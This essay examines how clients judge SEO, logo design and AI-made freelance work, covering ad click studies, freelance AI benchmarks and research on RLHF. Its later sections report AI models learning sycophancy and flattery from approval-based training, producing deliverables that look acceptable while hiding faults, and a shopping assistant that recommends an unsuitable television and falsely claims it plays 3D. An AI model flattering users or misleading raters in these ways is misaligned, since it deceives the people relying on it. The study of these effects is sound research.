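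Many owners had acted on their dissatisfaction. About 65% had used more than one provider, and a quarter had used three or more. Poor business results were the most common reason for switching, although Backlinko gives the share of switchers who cited them as 44% in one place and 82% in another. Either figure makes it hard to believe that clients never find out whether SEO worked.

Clients who left were slow to do so, staying for an average of two years. Two years at the average monthly fee would cost almost $12,000, though half of the owners spent less than $1,000 a year. A quarter of those surveyed were not sure what they were paying for, and half felt they needed more training to benefit fully from SEO.

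Owners who had stayed with their provider were twice as likely as those who had switched to call themselves extremely "web savvy". Expertise may have helped them choose a good seller or recognize slow progress. Rising traffic may also have made them feel savvy.

In the earlier example of Seller A and Seller B, experienced buyers knew the true value of both. But a real owner who dismisses a consultant knows only that this one disappointed her, not which others are good. Of the owners surveyed, 74% gave great weight to reputation when choosing a provider.

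Two of their other habits were more promising. According to Search Engine Land, 59% considered a provider's own Google ranking, which is at least a result the provider achieved in public, though possibly by methods that Google will later penalize. They also gave relatively little weight to case studies, the kind of success story that Ray found to be short-lived.

Australian evidence suggests much faster turnover. In 2023, the country's small business ombudsman (ASBFEO) found that one in three relationships between small businesses and digital marketing providers ended in a dispute, and almost 70% lasted less than a year. Providers often failed to explain the risks or be open about timeframes and results. These figures cover branding and website design as well as SEO, and some of the short relationships may have been single projects that ended as planned.

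A previous ombudsman, Kate Carnell, had singled out SEO, telling Elmas, a reporter for the business news site SmartCompany, that consultants were promising too much and delivering too little and that dozens of owners had complained. Some SEO companies had practically taken over clients' websites at the start of a contract and closed them permanently when it ended. Carnell was asking for complaints at the time, so the complaints don't show how common such conduct was, but a client who expects to lose her website has a strong reason to stay with a seller she knows is bad.

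Clients can also leave too soon. Honest SEO can take a year to show results, so a client who leaves after eight months may be dismissing a consultant whose work was about to succeed. A consultant who expects to be dismissed within a year also has less reason to do slow work and more reason to publish a hundred AI articles that will raise the figures by the next report.

The client may then blame the wrong consultant. Suppose the shop owner's first consultant fills her website with such articles, traffic peaks after ten months, and she ends the contract on good terms. She hires a second consultant, who starts rewriting the weakest pages. Three months later, Google demotes the whole site and traffic falls by half. The second consultant has to explain the loss, while the first can still show new clients the owner's five-star review and a graph of the earlier growth.

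## Do buyers of design choose what works on their customers?

A buyer of design, such as a shop owner who orders a logo, can see the whole product as soon as the designer sends it. But the shop owner wants the logo to make strangers notice and remember her shop, and her own reaction is weak evidence of theirs. She already knows the shop's name, and she will study the logo for much longer than anyone walking past.

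The logo a business owner likes best, the one an expert would recommend and the one her customers respond to best can all be different. She may love a thin gold script, while a professional designer warns that nobody can read it from across the street. The designer is also only predicting what passersby will do, but has probably seen more such predictions fail.

### What a sponsor's stars do to a logo

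In *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, Gross (2017) studied 4,294 logo contests on an online platform. In each contest, a sponsor, typically a small business, described what it wanted and offered a prize for its favorite design. The average contest lasted nine days, offered $295 and attracted 116 designs from 37 designers. During the contest, the sponsor could rate each design from one to five stars.

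Sponsors rated much more strictly than clients on freelance platforms, where most contracts end with five stars. They gave five stars to only 5% of the designs they rated, and three stars was the most common rating. One likely reason is that a low rating during a contest can still get the sponsor a better logo.

Designers used the star ratings to submit designs that sponsors rated higher. Gross compared designers who saw their first rating before submitting a second design with those whose rating came too late. Among designers whose first design earned one star, 51% of those who had seen the rating earned more stars from the same sponsor on their second, compared with 26% of those who hadn't. Among those whose first design earned three stars, the figures were 26% and 17%.

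The ratings also affected who stayed. About 70% of designers whose first rating was one star submitted nothing more, compared with 39% of those who started with four or five stars. Sponsors who rated every design typically attracted about 14 fewer designers than sponsors who rated none, but they were more likely to find a logo they thought worth the prize.

Gross simulated the contests to separate these effects. The number of five-star designs rose almost ninefold when ratings only helped designers improve, but just slightly when they only influenced who stayed. He concludes that a less talented designer who responds to feedback will eventually beat a more talented one who ignores it.

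That works very well for a sponsor whose taste matches her customers'. But if the shop owner loves thin gold script, the designer who discovers this first has an advantage, and one who insists on readable lettering will probably lose. Even a sponsor's taste can be hard to determine. Designs rated one or two stars won 1.4% of the contests that ended in a prize, perhaps because sponsors changed their minds or because one person rated the designs and another picked the winner.

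### Small variations or new ideas

In a second study, *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) used software to compare the designs themselves in 122 contests from 2013 and score their similarity from 0 to 1. In his illustration, two logos that shared a circular frame but were otherwise quite different scored 0.31, and two that differed mainly in their lettering scored 0.71.

Designers who received their first five-star rating and had no five-star rival usually submitted a near copy of the rated design next. The similarity of their designs to their best earlier work rose by 0.9 points relative to that of designers with low ratings. Having a five-star rival reversed about half of this effect.

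Gross explains the pattern with a model in which a designer's chance of winning is the total quality of her designs divided by the total quality of everyone's. As an invented example, suppose she has entered one logo of quality 10. A small variation on it would also have quality 10, while a new idea would have a 40% chance of quality 40 and a 60% chance of quality 2.5.

| Total quality of rivals' designs | Chance of winning if she stops | With a small variation | With a new idea |
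|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 79% |
| 40 | 20% | 33% | 37% |
| 400 | 2% | 5% | 6% |

The designer does slightly better with the variation when her rivals are weak, because she is already winning and has little to gain from a brilliant design. Against stronger rivals she needs a brilliant design, so the new idea is worth the gamble. If the field is very strong, even the new idea adds only about four percentage points to her chance of winning, which is worth less than $10 when the prize is $250, so she should quit if it would take $20 of her time.

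Designers with a five-star rating behaved much like this near the end of a contest. They were most likely to submit a small variation and carry on when they had no five-star rival (46%), and most likely to try something new when they had exactly one (52%). When they had three or more five-star rivals, the chance that a design would be their last approached 70%.

So a sponsor who gives five stars to the first logo she likes may spend the rest of the contest choosing among versions of it. To find out whether original designs were better than variations, Gross hired five professional designers to score all 316 five-star logos from 1 to 10. He excluded one designer who kept giving the lowest possible score. The other four scored the originals about half a standard deviation higher than the variations, and disagreed more about the originals.

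The professionals therefore saw differences among logos that had all earned the sponsors' top rating. The sponsors may have seen these differences too, but they could not give more than five stars. Gross had no data on what happened to the businesses afterwards, so neither study can show whether the sponsors or the professionals preferred logos that brought in customers.

### Advertisements that people can click on

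Advertising gives better evidence because advertisers can count clicks on an image. In some tests, the images people liked also did well. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, used seven AI models to make 10,320 marketing images and collected 254,400 human evaluations. AI images could beat human-made ones on quality, realism and aesthetics. The researchers also gave freelancers and the AI models the same briefs, and the best AI images again did very well. In a field test with more than 173,000 views, one AI banner got up to 50% more clicks per view than a professional stock photograph. That banner used the best image, so an advertiser who picks an AI image at random should expect a smaller gain.

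Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested more directly whether attractive images are enough. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes an AI system that made images for an outdoor-activities company. The system separately predicted how well an image would perform and whether it would suit the brand, and it learned from field tests which images to try next. The researchers compared its images on Instagram with those of a professional designer and those of another AI model optimized only for beauty.

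*AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, reports that out of every 10,000 views, the designer's images got 65 clicks, the beautiful AI images got 78, and the images chosen for performance got 98. An advertiser who judged only by looks would therefore have gained 13 of the 33 extra clicks and missed the other 20.

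The comparison involves one company and one designer. The winning system had also learned from customers' behavior, and a designer with the same information might have closed some of the gap. In a follow-up 18 months later, the AI images got 338 clicks per 10,000 views, and the company's human-designed campaign at the time got 324. The AI lead had shrunk from about 50% to 4%, although nobody had retrained the system.

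A much broader study found no advantage for AI images on average. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news websites. They found 1,186 cases, involving 202 advertisers, where an advertiser had launched AI and human-made images on the same day, in the same campaign, with links to the same page. Because advertisers keep successful advertisements running longer, the researchers stopped counting in each case as soon as one of the advertisements ended.

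The AI images scored higher on aesthetics than the human-made ones, but their click rates were not significantly different. Whether an image looked artificial mattered more. The researchers asked five online workers to judge whether each image came from AI or a person. AI images that didn't look like AI got clicks on 0.79% of views, compared with 0.67% for human-made images that didn't look like AI. Images that looked like AI did worse, whether AI had made them (0.62%) or not (0.55%). In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences, the odds of a click were a third higher for AI images that looked definitely human-made than for human-made images that also looked definitely human-made.

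Taboola's tool offered advertisers several images to choose from, so advertisers had approved every AI image in the study. Some of those images still looked artificial to other people and drew fewer clicks. Small, less experienced advertisers gained the most from AI. Companies that make money by buying cheap clicks and showing visitors more advertisements did worse with AI images than with their own. Exner and colleagues suggest that these companies had already refined their human-made advertisements through testing.

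The images came from a model that was already old by 2025, and images from newer models may look artificial less often. But viewers' beliefs can also change for reasons unrelated to the picture. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarizes research by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts. Telling people that AI had made an advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%. If both figures applied to the same advertisement, then for every 100 clicks on the human version, the AI version would get 119 without disclosure and about 82 with it.

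The same researchers found no significant gain from using AI to modify an expert's design. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31* reports that the field test ran on Google's advertising network and that the modified versions sometimes did worse than the originals. So a client who asks AI to improve the background of an advertisement she likes may gain less than one who starts again. However, some of the new advertisements also changed the product's design, and a shop can't use a picture of a bottle it doesn't sell.

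There is little evidence on whether extra clicks lead to extra sales. For campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. If that share is the same, extra clicks bring extra sales. But their estimate was imprecise, and they couldn't see the pages where visitors decided whether to buy.

None of these tests recorded which image the client liked best before seeing the clicks, so the aesthetic scores and the evaluators' opinions only stand in for the client's taste. An advertiser could test this directly by ranking a few images by preference, running all of them and comparing the results with her ranking. She would need to show each image about 12,000 times to detect a gap as large as the one between Daviet and Nishimura's AI system and their designer. The average advertisement in Exner and colleagues' full Taboola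 data got more than 50,000 views. A similar test of a logo is much harder, because a shop usually has one logo at a time and keeps it for years.

### What happened when AI images went on sale

Stock image websites license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large one that began accepting AI images in December 2022 if sellers labeled them. It still banned AI images of real brands. The researchers could therefore compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images appeared, with searches for brands such as Starbucks, where they didn't. All images sold at the same price, so AI sellers couldn't attract buyers by charging less.

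Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates of how the market changed.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers clearly wanted many of the AI images. But the number of images grew faster than sales, so the average new image was less likely to sell. The number of artists working without AI fell, though some of them may have adopted it rather than left. Goldberg told Stanford's business school that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

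That would be the reverse of Akerlof's used-car market, but it depends on what "good" means. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on sales from before AI arrived, then used it to predict whether buyers would choose an image. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model would pick the one that sold about 72% of the time. A rise in estimated quality therefore means new images looked more like those buyers used to choose. The researchers had no data on whether a blogger who licenses a picture, for example, attracts more readers with it.

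The evidence on variety has also changed. The 2025 paper estimated that variety rose by 28% to 35%, and Goldberg told Waikar that AI images weren't just copies of one another. The 2026 analysis found that AI images were heavily concentrated in a narrow range of characteristics, while artists working without AI moved into niches. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one measured how far new images were from the average image before AI, and many similar images could all be far from that average.

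Goldberg and Lam point out that buyers prefer pictures nobody has used before, partly to help their pages appear in search results. But a blogger comparing ten attractive AI images can't easily tell how many other websites will soon have similar ones.

Human artists also retreated on Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art, where viewers' attention matters as well as sales. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied artists who didn't make AI their main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators posted much less, and their work lost viewers' attention. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next, which AI had trouble producing. Illustrators who faced the most AI competition avoided the tags that AI images favored and drew a wider range of characters and fictional worlds.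 Viewers' attention still reflects a first impression, but the results for comic artists suggest that human artists lose less to AI where the audience can easily notice its mistakes.

### A logo in fifteen minutes

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports how 30 Bangladeshi freelancers said in mid-2025 that AI had changed their work. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI. One designer, Mostafizur Rahman, said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

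Prices had fallen too. Another freelancer, Sajjad Hossain, described an unwritten rule in his community against designing a logo for less than $5. By the time of the interview, people were charging $1, $2 or $3. He mainly blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, and then AI and template websites such as Canva. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, and Hasan presents their accounts as evidence of how it can happen rather than how often it does.

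A cheaper logo isn't necessarily worse for the designer or the client. If enough clients order, a designer who makes four logos an hour at $2 each earns $8 an hour, which is more than $5 for several days' work. The client could use her savings to show two logos to twenty strangers and ask them the next day which one they remember. But a designer who charges $2 can hardly afford to run that test for her or spend an hour asking who her customers are.

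Faster work also lets the client see more drafts, and she will probably find one she likes better among fifty than among three. But unless she also has a better way of judging what strangers will remember, the extra drafts mostly help her satisfy her own taste.

Some clients now cite AI to argue for paying less. Israt Jahan, who works in SEO and social media marketing, said that when she asks why an offer is low, clients reply, "I can do this with AI, too." Hasan notes that clients can make this argument without producing an AI design. A client may be right that AI could produce something they would like just as much, but neither the client nor the designer has evidence of how customers would respond to either version.

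Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer, said that many clients generate an idea with AI and send it to her as the brief, and she then has to redo it. She can see from such a brief exactly what the client likes, but may learn nothing about the people who are supposed to notice the design.

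## How is AI judged when it does paid freelance jobs?

AI developers now test their models on jobs that clients once paid freelancers to do. Under *acceptance grading*, a person inspects the work and judges whether a client would accept it. Under *test grading*, the work has to perform a task, such as processing an order without crashing. The grading method affects what developers build, because developers who want higher scores will improve whatever it rewards.

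### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 finished projects, including product animations, floor plans, logos and web games. Most came from freelancers hired through Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41. The freelancers reported originally earning an average of $633 per project and spending an average of 29 hours on it, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

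Each project consists of a brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out a series of steps by itself, receives the brief and the files but can't ask the client anything. Three evaluators then open the AI's work and the professional's work in a web viewer. They decide by majority whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They take 11 minutes on average, and stop early if they find a fatal flaw.

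Mazeika and colleagues had considered detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they rejected nearly everything. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables and had three possible answers, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every AI success, and they found no wrongly rejected work in 50 random comparisons.

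Most of the faults were easy to see. Of the AI deliverables, 45.6% were poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent, with some having several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

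Some of the rise to 15.8% came from giving agents more time and software. Agents in the original tests had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The later agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications.

### What evaluators can and can't detect

An evaluator can see whether a video is complete, a floor plan matches the client's sketch, or a logo looks amateurish. They can find other faults only by opening the right file. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would probably have been satisfied until a builder needed the model.

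The Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that, like a reward model, had to predict human verdicts. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about as much work from four earlier agents as people had, roughly 3%. On newer models, it passed more than twice as much work as people had, 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people had. The researchers think the judge passed too much work because AI agents are bad at operating the software needed to inspect it.

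The researchers measured the judge's error by comparing its verdicts with human ones. They can't check the human verdicts against results, because nobody recorded what happened when clients used the work. Comparing the AI's work with the professional's deliverable doesn't solve this problem. Mazeika and colleagues generally take a client's payment as proof that the professional completed the project, so the standard AI has to meet is also based on the client's approval at delivery.

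The benchmark also leaves out much of the work for which a quick inspection is least reliable. Mazeika and colleagues excluded SEO because nobody can evaluate it on the spot, and content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. The score therefore covers design much more than writing or SEO.

Newer agents also get help passing inspection. In the mid-2026 tests, a second AI agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. This should help the client by catching faults such as an eight-second video, but the first agent can only fix faults that the reviewer can find.

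### Experts who compare

An evaluator who knows the trade should miss less, just as expert readers noticed more than lay readers in the experiments on literary writing. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by AI and by a professional. They could sometimes guess which was which, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

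Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. This resembles Seller A beating Seller B, even though the buyers were experts who took their time.

But GPT-5's formatting faults affected more than appearance, since a slide with its text cut off is hard to use even if every figure on it is right. Black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had severe formatting errors. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a long set of instructions, mostly about checking its layouts. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions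 also told it to check that it had delivered what the task required, so better presentation may not explain the whole gain in win rate.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked new experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The most common answer was that a client could use it but the professional's was better. About 29% was unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. The new experts thought another 23% should have won. A win rate counts all these losses equally. The researchers didn't have GPT-5's winning work reviewed again, so they didn't count any serious faults that the first experts missed in it.

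Careful checking also uses up most of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for a job in which a professional tries AI once and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the AI's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so the expected time was about 360 minutes, 11% less than the professional would need alone. A client who accepts the work unread gets it about 90 times faster than a professional could produce it. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every failure, which would be hard for a shop owner even if she spent 109 minutes reviewing the work.

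Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score in February 2026, at 74%, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Brand and Burnham also note that little is known about whether experts in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index judge work as a customer with money at stake would, or only on superficial characteristics.

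### Checklists and software tests

In *UpBench*, Upwork researchers Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep personal taste out of the grading. They selected 322 simple, fixed-price Upwork jobs that clients had paid for. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, which had to be objective and quick to check, ideally within a minute or two. Freelancers then graded the AI's work, which passed only if it met every criterion they had labeled critical or important.

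Claude Sonnet 4 passed 39.8% of jobs on its first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. On the 43 writing jobs, the figures were 51%, 4% and 14%, in the same order. When freelancers explained what was wrong and the agents tried again, the overall figures rose to 51.2%, 32.3% and 33.5%. The researchers didn't test how many more jobs the agents would have passed on a second attempt without feedback.

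A checklist like this gives no credit for polish, and freelancers had to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality" when they wrote it. But an objective criterion isn't necessarily close to the client's goal. For example, one model criterion in the freelancers' instructions requires a text to contain 90 to 120 words. A blog post can meet that criterion without bringing the shop owner any customers. In Yi and colleagues' procedure, the agent also receives the checklist with the job, so it can work to the list and neglect everything else. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how often graders agreed, and that real clients also care about taste, polish and communication.

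Software jobs are easier to grade with tests. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 Upwork software jobs worth over $1 million in total. They range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In the coding jobs, the AI's program has to pass end-to-end tests, which run the whole program much as a user would. For an online shop, a test might put a jacket in the basket, pay for it and check that the order arrives. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, passed 26.2% of the coding jobs.

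In the other SWE-Lancer jobs, the AI chooses among competing technical proposals and gets credit when its choice matches the original hiring manager's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the manager's choice 44.9% of the time. These jobs are closer to acceptance grading, because an AI that chose a better proposal than the manager's would get no credit.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Top score |
|---|---|---|
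| Remote Labor Index | Most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | An expert rates it at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| UpBench | It meets every critical and important criterion | 39.8% on the first attempt (2025) |
| SWE-Lancer, coding jobs | The program passes end-to-end tests | 26.2% (early 2025) |

The scores aren't comparable across rows because the jobs and models differ. The SWE-Lancer and UpBench figures come from models that are now far out of date.

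Looking impressive doesn't help a program pass an end-to-end test. But a program that passes can still have faults that the test writers didn't think of, or be so badly organized that the next programmer has to start again. It also may not help the client's business, since an online shop's checkout can work perfectly even if nobody visits the shop.

### A Halloween advertisement

One project in the Remote Labor Index called for two Halloween advertisements for Facebook. They had to use the client's recipe pictures, announce a "SPOOKTACULAR SALE" with 20% off, and give the coupon code SPOOKY20. Evaluators accepted Manus's version. Nobody reported how many people used the coupon, so the rest of this example is invented.

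Suppose a designer makes an advertisement using the client's photograph of pumpkin soup unchanged, and an AI agent makes one that turns the soup into a glowing cauldron. Evaluators find the cauldron more fun and accept it. It also meets every item on a checklist, since the wording is right and the soup is recognizable. A software test confirms that the code SPOOKY20 takes 20% off at checkout. The shop then pays $400 to show each advertisement to 100,000 people, and earns $20 on each order before advertising costs.

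| | Designer's advertisement | AI advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Orders | 30 | 13 |
| Earnings before advertising costs | $600 | $260 |
| Profit or loss | $200 | −$140 |

More people click on the AI's advertisement, which shows a cauldron, but many leave when they find an ordinary soup. Only the designer's advertisement meets the standard of earning back its cost. Clicks are a better measure than an evaluator's opinion, but they would still have favored the AI's advertisement.

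The result could just as easily be the reverse, and in the field tests on advertising, AI images often did as well as human ones or better. The outcome test also costs $800 and takes as long as the campaign runs, whereas an evaluator needs about 11 minutes. With a tenth of the audience, the shop would expect about three orders from one advertisement and one from the other, too few to tell which works better. Researchers with 240 projects and several models to grade therefore have good practical reasons to use acceptance grading.

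### What a higher score means for a client

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI now serves some clients better. An AI that stops delivering corrupted files or videos that cut off after eight seconds has improved by almost any standard, because no client benefits from them.

The score doesn't mean that AI would serve 41.3% of freelance clients well, because the researchers made sure that each brief contained everything the agent needed, while real clients often leave out their goal. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to infer the missing context. Organizations that try AI on their own work can also be harder to satisfy. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models, including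 Fable 5.2, some of its real work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

As scores rise, hidden faults also make up a larger share of the failures that reach clients. Suppose one in ten accepted deliverables has a fault that appears only later. Out of 1,000 projects, an AI with a score of 2.5% produces 25 acceptable-looking deliverables, two or three of which have hidden faults. An AI with a score of 41.3% produces 413, about 41 of which have hidden faults. Clients are much better off with the second AI, because they also get about 372 sound deliverables instead of 22 or 23. But a developer who cut the rate of hidden faults from one in ten to one in a hundred would spare clients most of these faults without raising the score.

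## What happens when AI is trained on immediate approval?

Developers use people's judgments of AI work to grade models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A freelancer who learns what earns five stars responds to a similar signal, but AI training is easier to study because researchers can repeat it with a different kind of feedback and compare the results.

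### From comparisons to scores

The reward model, which predicts raters' choices, gives every answer a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that best match raters' choices. If raters pick A over B 55% of the time, A's score is 0.2 points higher, whether they liked A because it was more accurate or because it was longer.

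Developers then train the original model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × r)

Here k is the training pressure, or how much weight developers give to a high score compared with staying close to the earlier model.

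### How a slight preference grows

Suppose the shop owner tells an AI assistant that blogging always brings customers. Before training, the assistant agrees with her half the time and corrects her the other half. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so that answer scores 0.2 points higher than the correction. The middle column of this table shows how often the assistant agrees after training. The last column shows the same for an assistant that originally agreed only 1% of the time.

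| Training pressure (k) | Agrees, starting from 50% | Agrees, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7.0% |

If raters favor agreement even slightly, training on their approval can produce an assistant that agrees almost every time. This training changes an assistant much less if it already gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

Training on immediate approval can also make answers longer and more confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are long or assertive. Some developers have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If 16 answers differ only in length, and raters prefer longer answers just 51% of the time, this method picks the longest answer every time. Real answers also differ in quality, so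 a real improvement would often outweigh such a small bias.

Researchers had for some time suspected that raters encourage sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues wanted to know when training makes such a bias worse.

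They found that a majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make training increase it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth it endorses something so obviously wrong that 99% of raters reject it. The agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher in each of the first nine comparisons and 4.6 points lower in the tenth, so the reward model favors correction on average, and light training makes the assistant agree less. Raters may therefore protect users from blatant flattery better than from mild flattery. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the result.

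Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

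So the reward models favored the truth on most of these questions. But the questions were factual and had known answers, which a reward model can learn to recognize. It probably has less information for judging an answer when the shop owner asks whether her posts will bring in customers.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person shares any misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but clients who rate work they ordered are usually in that position.

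### Reward models can exaggerate raters' tastes

A reward model can also get raters' preferences wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers with more length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, increasing one feature at a time. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same data.

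Across the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

In a sample of the training data where only one of two answers contained jargon, raters picked that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it often came from a better-informed source. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two otherwise similar answers, people liked the one with added jargon less, but the reward models still tended to score it higher. The models had apparently learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

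The results for flattery were different. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time. But when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs directly, those models chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore get more flattery than people want.

The researchers partly fixed the reward models by training them on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattering answers a little less often than people did, and the new examples made them choose such answers even less often.

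Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the reward model against people's immediate preferences, so a perfect result would only mean that the model matched those preferences exactly. If an assistant uses more jargon than users like, users can complain, and the developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Errors that neither raters nor users notice are harder to correct.

### A television with the wrong resolution

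In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing raters the consequences would help. In their main experiment, they trained an AI shopping assistant. A simulated customer was offered three products and had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking it. The customer then bought one product or nothing.

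The researchers scored each outcome by its utility to the customer. Buying a product that didn't meet her requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. If she bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

In one example, the customer needed 8K resolution and preferred to pay as little as possible.

| Choice | Price | Resolution | Utility |
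|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly said that A and C had 8K resolution, then recommended B as the cheapest 8K television. It also wrongly said that B could play 3D movies. The customer bought B. When she rated the conversation, she would have believed she had found an 8K television for $428 less than C, so an honest assistant would have struggled to earn a higher rating. The assistant trained with hindsight feedback recommended C.

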